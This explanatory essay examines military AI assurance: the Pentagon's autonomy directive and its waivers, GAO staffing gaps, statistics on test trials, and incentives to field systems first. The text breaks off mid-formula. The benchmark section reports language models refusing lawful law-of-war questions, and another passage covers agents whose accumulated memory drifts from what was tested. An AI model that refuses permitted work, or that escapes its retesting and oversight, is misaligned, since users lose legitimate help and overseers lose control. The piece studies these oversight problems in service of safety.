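# Will militaries adopt rigorous AI safety measures before a war forces them to?

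## What counts as rigorous safety, and which conflict is meant

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs military tasks that normally require human perception or judgement, such as finding a vehicle in drone footage, ranking targets or steering a missile. Armed forces have used simple forms of it for decades. Many newer systems rely on machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by an engineer. These systems can do well in a laboratory and then fail badly when conditions change. In January 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) issued a strategy to become an "AI first" fighting force. By February the department had counted 378 separate uses of AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which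 audits federal agencies for Congress.

Whether militaries will adopt rigorous AI safety measures before a war forces them to depends on which AI systems are included, what "rigorous" means and which war is meant. The public evidence is mostly American because the United States publishes more of its rules and audits than most countries do.

### Three kinds of military AI

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This definition comes from the Pentagon's main directive on the subject, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The Congressional Research Service points out that the definition depends on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. It therefore covers some old weapons, such as the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on warships that can shoot at incoming missiles by algorithm once an operator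 switches that mode on. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s.

The same definition leaves out some new machines. The Bumblebee, a drone used in Ukraine, can complete an attack by itself, but only after a person has chosen the target, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. That makes it semi-autonomous under the directive. Other governments need not accept the American definition. A United Nations expert group adopted a report on these weapons on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Horowitz and Lauren Kahn note in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*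 that the negotiators have agreed on how to characterise such weapons but not yet on how to define them.

The characteristic failure of an autonomous weapon is an unintended engagement, meaning force against people or objects that the commander did not mean to hit. Coding errors, jamming, decoys and unforeseen situations can all cause one. Horowitz illustrates the problem with a much older, semi-autonomous weapon, a missile that a pilot fires at what she believes is an enemy radar. Without further supervision, the missile flies some distance, turns on its seeker, finds a radar and destroys it, even if that radar is on the roof of a school.

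A decision-support system proposes targets, priorities or plans, which a person then approves. The Pentagon's Maven, which detects and identifies objects in imagery and video, is the best-known American example, and US Central Command used it in the 2026 campaign against Iran. With these systems, a weapon may work perfectly and still hit the wrong thing because the person who approved the target trusted a bad suggestion or had no time to question it. Horowitz considers generals who over-trust their dashboards a bigger danger than killer drones. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover software that only recommends targets, even though such software can shape every strike in a campaign.

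General-purpose language models, the technology behind chatbots, reach the most people. Use of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for them, grew from 80,000 personnel in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, in a workforce of about 3.5 million. These figures come from the Pentagon official Emil Michael, as reported in ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. Michael also said that a model can draft a report to Congress in five hours, instead of 200 hours of staff time. A failure here is a false statement or an omission in fluent prose that other people then rely on, and the harm may be hard to trace. A mistake in a report to Congress can also weaken oversight of the other two kinds of system, because Congress oversees them partly through such reports.

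The same product can move from one kind to another as people change how they use it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. In the doctrine, the Pentagon says that humans currently initiate actions, but it foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." A targeting aid that starts to initiate actions takes on the risks of an autonomous weapon, even if people still call it an aid. The Pentagon says publicly that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

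### Assurance and the five tests

Assurance is the process of producing evidence that a system will do what it should, and nothing it shouldn't, in its intended conditions. The term also covers the evidence itself. Much of this evidence comes from test and evaluation, which consists of developmental trials while engineers build the system and operational trials with ordinary troops in realistic conditions.

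That definition depends heavily on the phrase "intended conditions". The AI Now Institute, a research group that favours a moratorium on military AI, argues that an evaluation of such systems is useful only if the evaluator names the use, sets measures and thresholds, and then checks whether the system meets them. This is ordinary safety engineering, and one can accept it without sharing the group's politics. It also shows why language models are the hardest of the three kinds to assure. The makers of a gun that shoots down missiles can list the targets, ranges, weather and jamming it must cope with, but nobody can write such a list for an assistant that 1.5 million people use for all kinds of work. Horowitz and Kahn argue that building a language model into a weapon would greatly expand the testing needed to prove that it works, for a benefit that is not yet clear.

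Assurance still allows some risk. Under Directive 3000.09, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. Somebody has to decide what is acceptable, and if that person is the one who most wants the system delivered, a safety measure can look thorough but offer little protection.

For this question, adoption is rigorous when the safety checks are binding, funded and staffed, independent of the programme, able to stop fielding, and continued after fielding. Two measures at opposite extremes illustrate these criteria: a memo of principles, and a hypothetical certificate required before any unit may deploy a system.

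| Test | The certificate passes because | The memo fails because |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | No unit may switch the system on without it | Managers may follow the principles or not |
| Funded and staffed | The certifying office has its own budget and enough testers | Nobody receives money or posts to apply the principles |
| Independent of the programme | The people who sign do not answer to the programme's manager | The programme grades itself |
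| Able to stop fielding | A refusal keeps the system out of service | A poor grade changes nothing |
| Continued after fielding | The certificate lapses when the software, the targets or the enemy's methods change | Attention ends on delivery |

The Pentagon issued its ethical principles for AI as a memo in 2020, and its tenets of "responsible AI" as another in 2021. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, said of the tenets that "it's not a department instruction" (NPR story on KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

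A measure can pass some of the tests and still achieve little. Under a binding rule without testers, systems are either approved without real review or left waiting, and the delay gives commanders a good reason to ask for exceptions. An independent office that cannot stop anything can report honestly, but nobody has to act on its reports. Even a measure that passes all five tests can rest on a poor trial, because the tests measure whether an institution has the means and the power to catch a failure, not whether its methods are good enough to find one.

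Directive 3000.09 comes fairly close to the certificate. Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. They must verify that a monitoring regime is in place, and the weapon needs a new review if its algorithms or intended targets change substantially. The directive is weaker on independence. The approving officials sit outside the individual programme, but one of the three who decide on fielding is the under secretary responsible for acquisition, whose job is to get equipment to the troops.

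Officials can also grant a waiver, a formal decision to field a system without meeting a requirement that would otherwise apply. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. A check can still be worth having if it is sometimes waived, since an armed force under attack may have good reason to use a half-tested system, but waivers have to stay rare. The legal commentary *Governance as a “Blocker”* argues that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy has already shifted the balance towards waivers. The strategy treats testing and authorisations to operate (the approvals a system needs before it may run) as "blockers", and a new Barrier Removal Board can waive them. If the commentary is right, the certificate still exists but its holder can negotiate over it, and the check no longer reliably stops a system from being fielded.

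### Rules on paper and checks in practice

The text of a rule and its use need separate scores, as the history of the senior review shows. The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, but in 2019 a spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Breaking Defense (2023) gave two possible explanations: no proposed weapon had the features that trigger the review, or officials had granted waivers. Human Rights Watch (2023) counts the waiver among the significant loopholes that the 2023 revision left in place.

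The innocent explanation is plausible. The directive exempts weapons from senior review if they defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against incoming attack under an operator's supervision, as the Phalanx gun does. Seven years without a review are therefore as consistent with full compliance as with avoidance. The rule scores high on most of the tests on paper, but this evidence doesn't show whether it scores high or low in practice.

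Staffing is easier to check, and it shows a clear gap between policy and practice. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), citing the GAO review, reports that the office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's own plan remained incomplete in April. Of ten officials GAO surveyed about their AI projects, three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment. These ten projects, some of them at an early stage, come from a total of more than 300, so they can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole Pentagon. They do show that publishing a tenet on monitoring does not ensure that anyone carries it out.

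A military can also keep a term while changing what it means. The Pentagon still uses the term "responsible AI", but under the January 2026 strategy it covers using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Checking only whether the term is still in use would miss this change.

A unit may also test a drone thoroughly when no rule requires it, but the practice may end when its commander leaves. In an October 2026 letter on Project Agincourt, a Pentagon initiative to speed up the adoption of robotic systems, two officials promised that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". The Pentagon plans to use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which ones to buy in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Exercises can provide real assurance before a war, but combat performance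 can be measured only after a system is fielded. A drone that destroys many enemy vehicles may also score well even if it hits things it should not.

### Which war, and which deadline

"Before a conflict forces the issue" can mean before armed forces use AI in any war. On this reading the answer is no. Militaries had autonomous weapons in service about thirty years before the Pentagon wrote its first policy on them. Those weapons went through ordinary weapons testing, so arguably only the rule for autonomy came late, not safety as such. But armed forces have since used newer AI in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, and the staffing and monitoring gaps that GAO found in the newer systems were still there in 2026.

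"Before a war" can also mean before a war between major powers, and then the answer is still open. There may be less time than it seems, because the pressure to cut testing short can build before the war starts. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), warns that competition can create this pressure, and that historically it is highest immediately before and during wars. Each side may rush for fear that the other will deploy first. A check that officials can waive for urgent need would then face its hardest test in the crisis before the fighting. Rigorous checks in one country also offer limited protection against malfunctions in the other's systems, so a yes for the United States alone would only partly answer the question.

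The remaining reading sets the deadline at a failure publicly traced to AI, so the answer depends on whose attribution counts. The AI Now Institute holds that the Israeli targeting systems Lavender and Gospel facilitated massacres of civilians in Gaza. If an advocacy group's attribution is enough, the failure happened before militaries adopted rigorous safety measures. Outsiders cannot check the claim well, because evaluations of the systems are not public. A strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab killed an estimated 120 children, and the Pentagon announced an investigation, but Bloomberg's account does not attribute the strike to AI. If the standard is an official finding that the software was a cause, the deadline may never arrive for a decision-support system, since a person approved the target and the records are usually secret. An armed force could even keep the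 deadline from arriving by saying nothing, so it is a weak measure of safety, though it may predict public pressure well.

### Forcing events and ordinary learning

A forcing event is an accident, battlefield failure or crisis after which an armed force adopts a safety measure that was already available. The measure's earlier availability distinguishes this from ordinary learning. Suppose a drone's software mistakes ambulances for army trucks in snow. If a winter exercise reveals this previously unknown fault and engineers correct it, the force has learned in the ordinary way. If testers had asked for winter trials, but the programme obtained a waiver to skip them and the force made them compulsory only after a drone struck an ambulance, the strike was a forcing event.

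Most accidents don't force militaries to adopt safety measures. CNAS observes that militaries may be relatively tolerant of accidents, which are a routine part of operations and even of training. Learning from ordinary experience also requires procedures. Before fielding an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, officials must verify that tests have shown that the system can be reprogrammed fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Buyers also have to share what they learn, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* argues for doing so to help agencies apply lessons from earlier purchases.

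The targeting doctrine of April 2026 contains new material on reducing civilian harm, and it came only weeks after the Pentagon announced the Minab investigation. The timing alone is weak evidence that the strike caused the revision. A Joint Staff spokesperson described the revision as the result of a multi-year process, and the Bloomberg report leaves open whether the document reflects lessons from the Iran war.

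Stronger evidence comes from documents that predate the failure, such as refused requests, waivers and rejected recommendations. In a review of weapons testing, GAO made 13 recommendations, including changes to involve testers in planning weapons acquisitions. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. If it adopts the rejected recommendation after a failure in war, the review will be evidence that the measure was available earlier.

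## How a military AI system is tested and approved

Suppose the US Army wants a small armed drone with software that recognises enemy armoured vehicles in video. The programme must state the conditions in which the software has to work, gather data, and run trials during development and again with ordinary troops. It must also get permission to connect the drone to military networks and a legal review. Some versions of the drone also need the Pentagon's senior review. Once soldiers have the drone, somebody must monitor its performance and retest it when the software changes.

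The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) contains many of the rules for such a drone. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report.

### Conditions, data and trials

Under the directive, an engagement must stay within limits of time and place that match the commander's intent. If the drone cannot keep to them, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Testers can check this only if the written requirement specifies those limits, along with the vehicle types, light, weather and jamming that the recogniser must handle. A vague requirement weakens every later step. "Armoured vehicles in Europe" would cover almost any trial and almost any later use. "Six named vehicle types,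 by day, without snow, from below 300 metres" gives testers something to check and commanders a limit to respect. The decision authority, the official who approves a programme's move from one stage to the next, can send a vague requirement back.

The recogniser also needs thousands of labelled images, and there is little written guidance on them. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined what guidance the rules give a programme office. They took two invented programmes through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. One was an AI system that combines imagery, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a person. The other was a conventional flight planner, included to separate problems specific to AI from general vagueness in the rules. Lugo and Davis rated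 the guidance on five concerns as explicit, partial or absent.

For the targeting system, only the guidance on testing was explicit. The guidance on data, cybersecurity and traceability, management after fielding, and human oversight was partial, though no area lacked guidance entirely. The same rules were generally good enough for the flight planner. The programme must plan how to protect its datasets and secure the rights to use them, but no rule sets minimum standards for recording where training images came from, how accurate the labels are or which version of the dataset trained which model. The decision authority can still refuse a poor data plan, but it has no standard to judge the plan by. An army could therefore field a working image recogniser and discover a year later that it can't be retrained.

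One author, who has experience in defence acquisition, assigned all of these ratings, so there is no measure of whether a second analyst would agree. Lugo and Davis also studied documents rather than real programmes, and a competent office may fill the gaps on its own. They assessed the rules as of November 2025, so their findings provide a baseline for studying the effects of the January 2026 strategy, but no evidence of those effects.

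A Pentagon manual quoted in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper by a Navy engineering officer (Courtney, 2026), requires government test datasets to be independent of the contractor's training data. If pictures of the same tank in the same field appear in both sets, the recogniser may pass the test by recognising the field instead of the tank. Independent data are harder to get when the contractor owns most of the images, or when two services label their images by different conventions and testers must reformat everything first.

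Developmental trials come next. The Army runs them, and the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering oversees and evaluates them. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour, attack the software as an enemy hacker would, and confirm that the algorithms can be reprogrammed quickly on new data. Lugo and Davis rated this area as explicit only because they counted supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office. The pathway's core rules contain much less about statistical performance. An office that overlooks the supplement may fall back on the pass-or-fail checks that suit a flight planner, and approve a recogniser on its average accuracy without learning that it does badly at dusk. The decision authority can stop the drone after a bad result at this stage.

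The operational test adds people who try to fool the drone. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the test plans for major programmes and any others placed under the office's oversight, and can delay a test by rejecting its plan. A cheap drone may not be covered by this oversight. The Army must still test it, because the directive's testing rules apply regardless of how a system is bought or whether the office oversees it. But in that case the Army, which wants the drone, also designs and judges the test.

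Testing may become even less independent under Project Agincourt. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* names a single joint task force as the organisation to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. An organisation that deploys drones has a reason to pass them. It also has soldiers who know what makes a drone useful, and working closely with them can make a trial more realistic, though it makes the verdict less independent. MeriTalk reported that the project's October letter gave no start date for operational testing.

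### Security authorisation and legal review

Before the drone's software can run on a military network, an official must grant it an authority to operate, a formal decision that its security risks are acceptable. Courtney puts the usual wait at three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. In the Army, authorisation for the office network does not carry over to devices in the field, so each setting needs its own assessment.

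The length of the wait is a poor measure of safety, because a recogniser can be well protected against intruders and still mistake a bus for a tank. The delay at this step is easier to see than the benefit, so the step is an obvious candidate for a waiver from the Barrier Removal Board, unless a law requires it. Courtney complains that the board deals with obstacles one at a time after they arise, and does not create a standing process for one service to accept a model that another has approved.

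Military services currently have no duty to accept, or even read, each other's test evidence. Each sets its own requirements for sample sizes, statistical methods and adversarial tests. Courtney gives the example of an Air Force model that predicts faults in aircraft engines, which the Navy would have to evaluate from scratch if it wanted to adapt the model for ship turbines. He regards this mainly as waste, and a common standard would save time. But a second evaluation on different data can also catch problems the first one missed, so skipping it is safe only if the first evaluation was sound.

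Lugo and Davis also found no clear requirement to link a fielded release to the exact data, model weights, software and settings that produced it. Without that record, investigators might be unable to tell whether a wrong strike was caused by a coding fault or by training data that an enemy had poisoned. A Pentagon instruction in effect since 8 September 2026 requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. That rule is aimed at AI that helps programmers, so it may not cover the images used to train the recogniser.

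The legal step is the weapons review, which determines whether armed forces can use a new weapon lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to conduct these reviews. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review whenever a service buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The drone's review would depend largely on whether it can tell military vehicles from civilian ones in the stated conditions. Lawyers cannot learn this from the design, so they depend on the trials. If the trials are weak, the review will be weak too, even if its legal reasoning is faultless.

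A finding that the drone is unlawful should stop it, since the directive requires the services to support only lawful weapons. A legal problem introduced by an update is more likely to be missed, because nobody sends a retrained model back to the lawyers if the programme treats it as routine maintenance rather than a modification of the weapon.

### The senior review

Whether the drone needs the senior review depends on how soldiers use the recogniser. If the software outlines a tank on a screen and a soldier picks that tank for the drone to home in on, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon and is exempt. The soldier could instead send the drone to search an area and attack any tank of a certain model. Under the directive, a model of tank is a type of target and not a "specific target group", so the drone, not the soldier, selects the target. This makes it an autonomous weapon, even if the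 soldier can call off the attack.

The same code could also run on an unarmed scout drone that passes coordinates to an artillery battery. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to unarmed platforms, so neither the senior review nor the directive's testing rules would cover that use. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, sees the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap. The definition is fairly clear for the Army's drone, but three uses with similar consequences for the people on the ground still get three different levels of scrutiny.

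Besides the defensive systems on bases and crewed vehicles, the review exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The defensive exemptions cover only weapons designed to target objects, not people. The directive also leaves out cyber weapons. Horowitz told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed them.

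For a weapon that does need the review, the three officials at each approval have their own list of things to verify.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force | Training, doctrine and the system itself have been shown to allow it |
| Limits on an engagement | The weapon keeps to set times and areas, or else stops or asks the operator | Operators can understand the controls and switch functions off |
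| People and objects that are not targets | The design and planned use account for the risk to them | No separate item |
| Failure and interference | The design minimises both | Protections are in place, and a monitoring regime looks for changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic trials, including enemy action | Trials have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can correct it quickly |
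| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a review |

Both lists also require consistency with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. Any one of the three officials can stop the weapon by withholding approval.

The under secretary for research and engineering, who oversees developmental testing, signs off before development, when only test plans exist. Before fielding, when the results are available, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment signs off instead. The director of operational testing does not sign off at either stage. Both testing offices have representatives in a working group that supports the review, so the people who know the results best can give advice but have no power to refuse approval for fielding.

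There is a reasonable case for keeping testers out of the decision. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) points out that fielding a system also means weighing military need, cost and schedule, which is usually the job of an authority outside the test organisation. But testers without a vote depend on the people who sign the approval to take bad test results seriously.

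The service also makes the first judgement about whether its weapon is exempt. Pentagon guidance is supposed to require the service to document that judgement, but the working group advises the service only if asked. A service in a hurry could describe the search-and-attack drone as a tool for striking targets that an operator has already chosen. The directive does close one loophole by counting a prototype as fielded once a unit has it for operational use, whatever the contract calls it. Trials, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding.

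Any of the four officials involved in the two approvals may ask the deputy secretary of defense for the urgent-need waiver. On paper, a drone with a waiver would still need testing and a legal review, because the directive's testing rules and general legal review requirement are in other sections that stay in force. But the waiver clause sets no expiry date, so it does not require officials to reconsider a waiver once the urgency has passed. Outsiders cannot tell how often these reviews and waivers happen. When asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had been through the review, a Pentagon official said that he could not comment on individual systems, according to Human Rights Watch.

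### After the drone reaches the field

Enemy camouflage and the seasons will change, and the contractor will send updates. The Department of Defense directive requires the service that owns the drone to watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests. After the initial operational test, engineers must check that an update has not damaged critical safety features, and a change that creates a new mode of behaviour needs separate trials. Commanders may use the drone only in ways consistent with its testing and approval. So the Army can withdraw the drone, and a commander can decline to use it somewhere new.

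A substantial change to a system's algorithms, targets, mission, surroundings or expected countermeasures can require a new senior review. But the directive sets no numerical threshold for "substantial", and a programme could make twenty updates that are each too small to qualify but together produce a very different recogniser.

Lugo and Davis found the same weakness in the software pathway. Government-wide purchasing guidance supports contract terms for continued testing and for returning to an earlier version, but no standard sets how much accuracy a model can lose before the programme must retrain it or seek a new authorisation. They worry that offices will treat a new model like an ordinary software patch. That would usually be fine for a flight planner, because an engineer can read what changed. But retraining a recogniser can unintentionally change how it responds to some vehicles.

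### How many clean trials are enough

Count as one trial each vehicle that testers show to the recogniser, and as a failure each wrong label, such as a civilian lorry marked as a tank. Let p be the chance of a failure in one trial. If p stays the same and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1−p)^n. Testers want such a lucky run to be unlikely, with a probability of no more than α, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence. Solving (1−p)^n = α for n gives

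n = ln(α) / ln(1−p)

rounded up to a whole number.

Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 at 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995. A recogniser with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 still has about a 26% chance of failing the 299-trial test. A test that allows one failure needs 473 trials to support the same claim of a rate below 1 in 100.

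At 50 trials a day, 2,995 trials take 60 days. The Pentagon aims to deploy newly released commercial models within 30 days. That limit would allow 1,500 trials, which, if none fail, are enough to show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 500. At a rate of 1 in 500, a force that looks at 10,000 civilian vehicles would mislabel about 20 of them. The rate is also an average over all conditions. If the Army wants separate evidence for six combinations of terrain and light, there is time for only 250 trials of each, enough to show a failure rate below about 1 in 84 if none fail.

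Simulation can supply far more trials than a test range, and the directive calls for engineers to retest updates with automated tools such as modelling whenever feasible. But simulated trials are as informative as live ones only if the recogniser makes the same mistakes on simulated vehicles as on real ones. Live trials are also less informative when they reuse the same vehicles. Fifteen hundred passes over the same ten vehicles on one range are not 1,500 independent trials, because a recogniser that identifies a vehicle correctly once will probably do so again.

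The formula gives the failure rate only for conditions like those of the test, and an enemy has good reason to change them. Suppose the recogniser mislabels one vehicle in five when branches cover the roof, and one in 200 vehicles in the trials was covered this way. These errors add only 1 in 1,000 to the overall failure rate, so testers could well miss the weakness. If enemy crews notice it and cover every vehicle, the failure rate rises to one in five. More trials of the same kind would not have helped much. Testers would have had to search for such weaknesses deliberately, which is why the directive requires trials against opponents who adapt.

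Retraining a recogniser gives it a new failure probability, p, so the earlier clean trials still count only if somebody can show that the update did not change the relevant behaviour. A programme that replaced its model every 30 days would never finish a 60-day test on any version.

### Agents that plan and remember

A recogniser at least does the same kind of task each time, turning an image into a label. An agentic system pursues a goal through a series of steps, choosing which sources to consult and which tools to use. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use such systems to scan intelligence and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

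Richard and colleagues asked whether such promises could be kept with existing methods. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. From the practices they inferred eight assumptions that testers make, all of which agentic systems weaken. These include the assumptions that one can list the inputs in advance, that repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process, and that a component behaves much the same once it is part of a larger system.

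The formula depends on the assumption about repeated trials. Each step of an agent's work becomes the input to the next, so a small early variation can lead to a different plan. Two staffs could give the same planning agent the same problem and receive different options, even if neither made a mistake. Testers can still run the agent many times and measure the spread, but they need to judge whole sequences of steps, because the agent may take an unsafe action on the way to an acceptable final answer.

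Test results go out of date as an AI system accumulates memory. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of the ships around a naval task group and passes it from one watch to the next. The picture includes the agent's own earlier inferences, which aren't distinguished from what the sensors detected. The system now behaves differently than it did in testing, but nothing triggers a retest because nobody has changed the software. Wiping the memory would restore the system that was tested, but would also make it much less useful.

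In another scenario, separate agents plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance. Each plan is sound by itself, but the plans rest on different assumptions about where the forces will be, and the conflict appears only when another agent combines them. Testing each planning agent separately would not have revealed the problem. Staff officers used to discover such conflicts by talking to each other, and the agent that combines the plans replaces some of those conversations.

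Richard and colleagues think that testers can still support narrower claims about these systems if testing methods mature: that an agent is reliable in one defined role, that its results vary by a known amount, or that a separate program blocks certain actions unless a person has authorised them. Because some evidence can come only from use, they would have officials keep renewing the decision to field a system, with an expiry date for the evidence and a named owner for the remaining risk. That would be much stronger monitoring than the Pentagon's present rules require.

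The argument is mostly inference. Richard and colleagues ran no trials, much of the literature they used was written before agentic systems entered service, and classified programmes may already have better methods. They also did not assess whether human supervisors can control such agents, although they describe how approval can become routine when recommendations arrive faster than officers can examine them. Even so, the weaknesses follow from how the systems work, and removing them would take a specific new method.

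### Testing language models on the rules of war

Language models can also take written tests. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is one such test, based on the American law of war manual, Marine Corps training material on rules of engagement, and the Pentagon's ethics regulation. It has 519 multiple-choice questions, each with three options, in 12 categories. Models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families drafted the questions from passages of the source texts, and people checked that the passages supported the answers.

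The team reports testing 21 models without giving them examples or prompting them to reason step by step. The best, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, averaged 95.4% across the categories, and the weakest, Mistral 7B, averaged 81.1%. Models did worse on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees than on well-structured rules such as weapons control status. Refusals were rare, even though the count included any reply that didn't match one of the three options. Qwen 3 Next 80B had the highest rate, at 1.7%, or nine questions. Johns and colleagues still treat refusals as a concern because models refused some lawful questions about the use of force, where wording such as "hostile intent" seemed to trigger a safety filter.

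Some of the reported numbers are inconsistent, but this doesn't change the broad result. The accuracy table covers 20 models, not 21, and DeepSeek R1 is reported to have refused questions in nine categories, although the refusal table lists only seven refusals for it in total. The choice of models is a bigger limitation. Many are small, because the team wanted models that could run on equipment in the field, and the strongest systems of late 2026 are not included.

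The questions may also be easier than they look. In a published example, a strike on a valuable target will probably kill 15 civilians. One of the two wrong answers forbids any attack that harms civilians, and the other gives civilians killed incidentally no protection. A model can rule out both and pick the legal standard without deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive, which is the hard part of the commander's decision.

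Johns and colleagues suggest that procurement officers require commercial models to pass the benchmark before connecting them to secure networks. It could reasonably keep out a model that gets basic rules wrong. They also warn that a high score does not show that a model is ready for autonomous use, because the questions involve no long plans, deceptive enemies, uncertain sensors or broken communications.

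## Why armed forces field first and test later

Officials feel the drawback of longer testing immediately, because troops cannot use a system that is still in trials. The benefit, a failure that never happens, goes mostly to soldiers and civilians who have no say in the fielding date. Most of those who do, from the government to the contractor, would be hurt more by a delay than by a failure.

### Who pays for delay and who pays for failure

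A government that delays a weapon to test it may face a better-armed rival, and its own troops and citizens would suffer. But if an autonomous weapon fails and kills civilians abroad, or starts a fight that neither side wanted, much of the harm falls on people the government does not answer to. The government therefore has a reason to take more risk than it would if all the victims were its own voters.

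The army, navy and air force compete for money, and a service that delays fielding AI may lose some. In its January strategy, the Department of War (2026) told officials to measure how much people use AI systems and how far the systems help the mission, and to base future funding mainly on those measures. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI or autonomy face a funding review. A system still in trials has few users to count. A failure ought to lower a system's score for helping the mission, but only if somebody records it, and people tend to produce whatever their superiors count. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, gave an example in a 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to predict an American surprise attack. KGB officers earned credit for bringing in information,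 so they fed the system bogus reports.

Programme managers answer for meeting the schedule. Under the strategy, the leaders of seven "pace-setting" AI projects report monthly on how fast they deploy. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, said these measures would become benchmarks across the department, according to the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*. He told anyone who wanted to block progress, "You can work somewhere else." A missed deadline damages a manager's record immediately, but the system may not fail until after the manager has changed jobs.

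The developers of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to take off vertically, cut testing under schedule pressure. They planned 103 tests of vortex ring state, in which a rotor descends into its own turbulent air and loses lift, but ran only 33. In April 2000, vortex ring state caused a crash that killed 19 service members. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) quotes the programme manager as saying that a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing they could.

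Managers often know about risks. Six of the ten officials in GAO's survey said their teams had identified risks in using their projects in operations, KJZZ reported, and four said their project's requirements did not align with the responsible AI tenets. The first figure isn't alarming by itself, because competent teams find risks. But a manager who has found a risk must still decide whether to spend months addressing it.

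A commander in combat comes closest to bearing the consequences of both delay and failure. Troops may die in attacks that a new tool would have stopped, or they may die because the tool is faulty. The risk of delay is easier to see, because the commander has seen recent casualties but has only an estimate of the tool's failure rate, often from its supplier. Armed forces are also used to accidents. Scharre notes that accidents outside combat killed more than 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020, nearly 32% of all deaths in the force.

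The contractor loses sales by waiting, because the strategy makes the 30-day target for new commercial models a primary criterion for buying them. If a product fails, the contractor may have some protection from lawsuits. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that a military contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not. This defence may apply less well to a language model than to the helicopter in that case, because a model's uses are hard to specify. The contractor could also lose its next contract after a bad failure.

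### When more testing is worth the wait

An official who is considering T more months of testing can compare the failure losses that testing would prevent with the cost of waiting. Let L be the loss from a serious failure, p₀ the chance of one if the system enters service now, and p₁ the chance after more testing. The official bears only a share b of that loss. Each month of having the system is worth v, and F is the expected loss from falling behind a rival during the delay. More testing is worthwhile for this official only if

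b × (p₀ − p₁) × L > T × v + F

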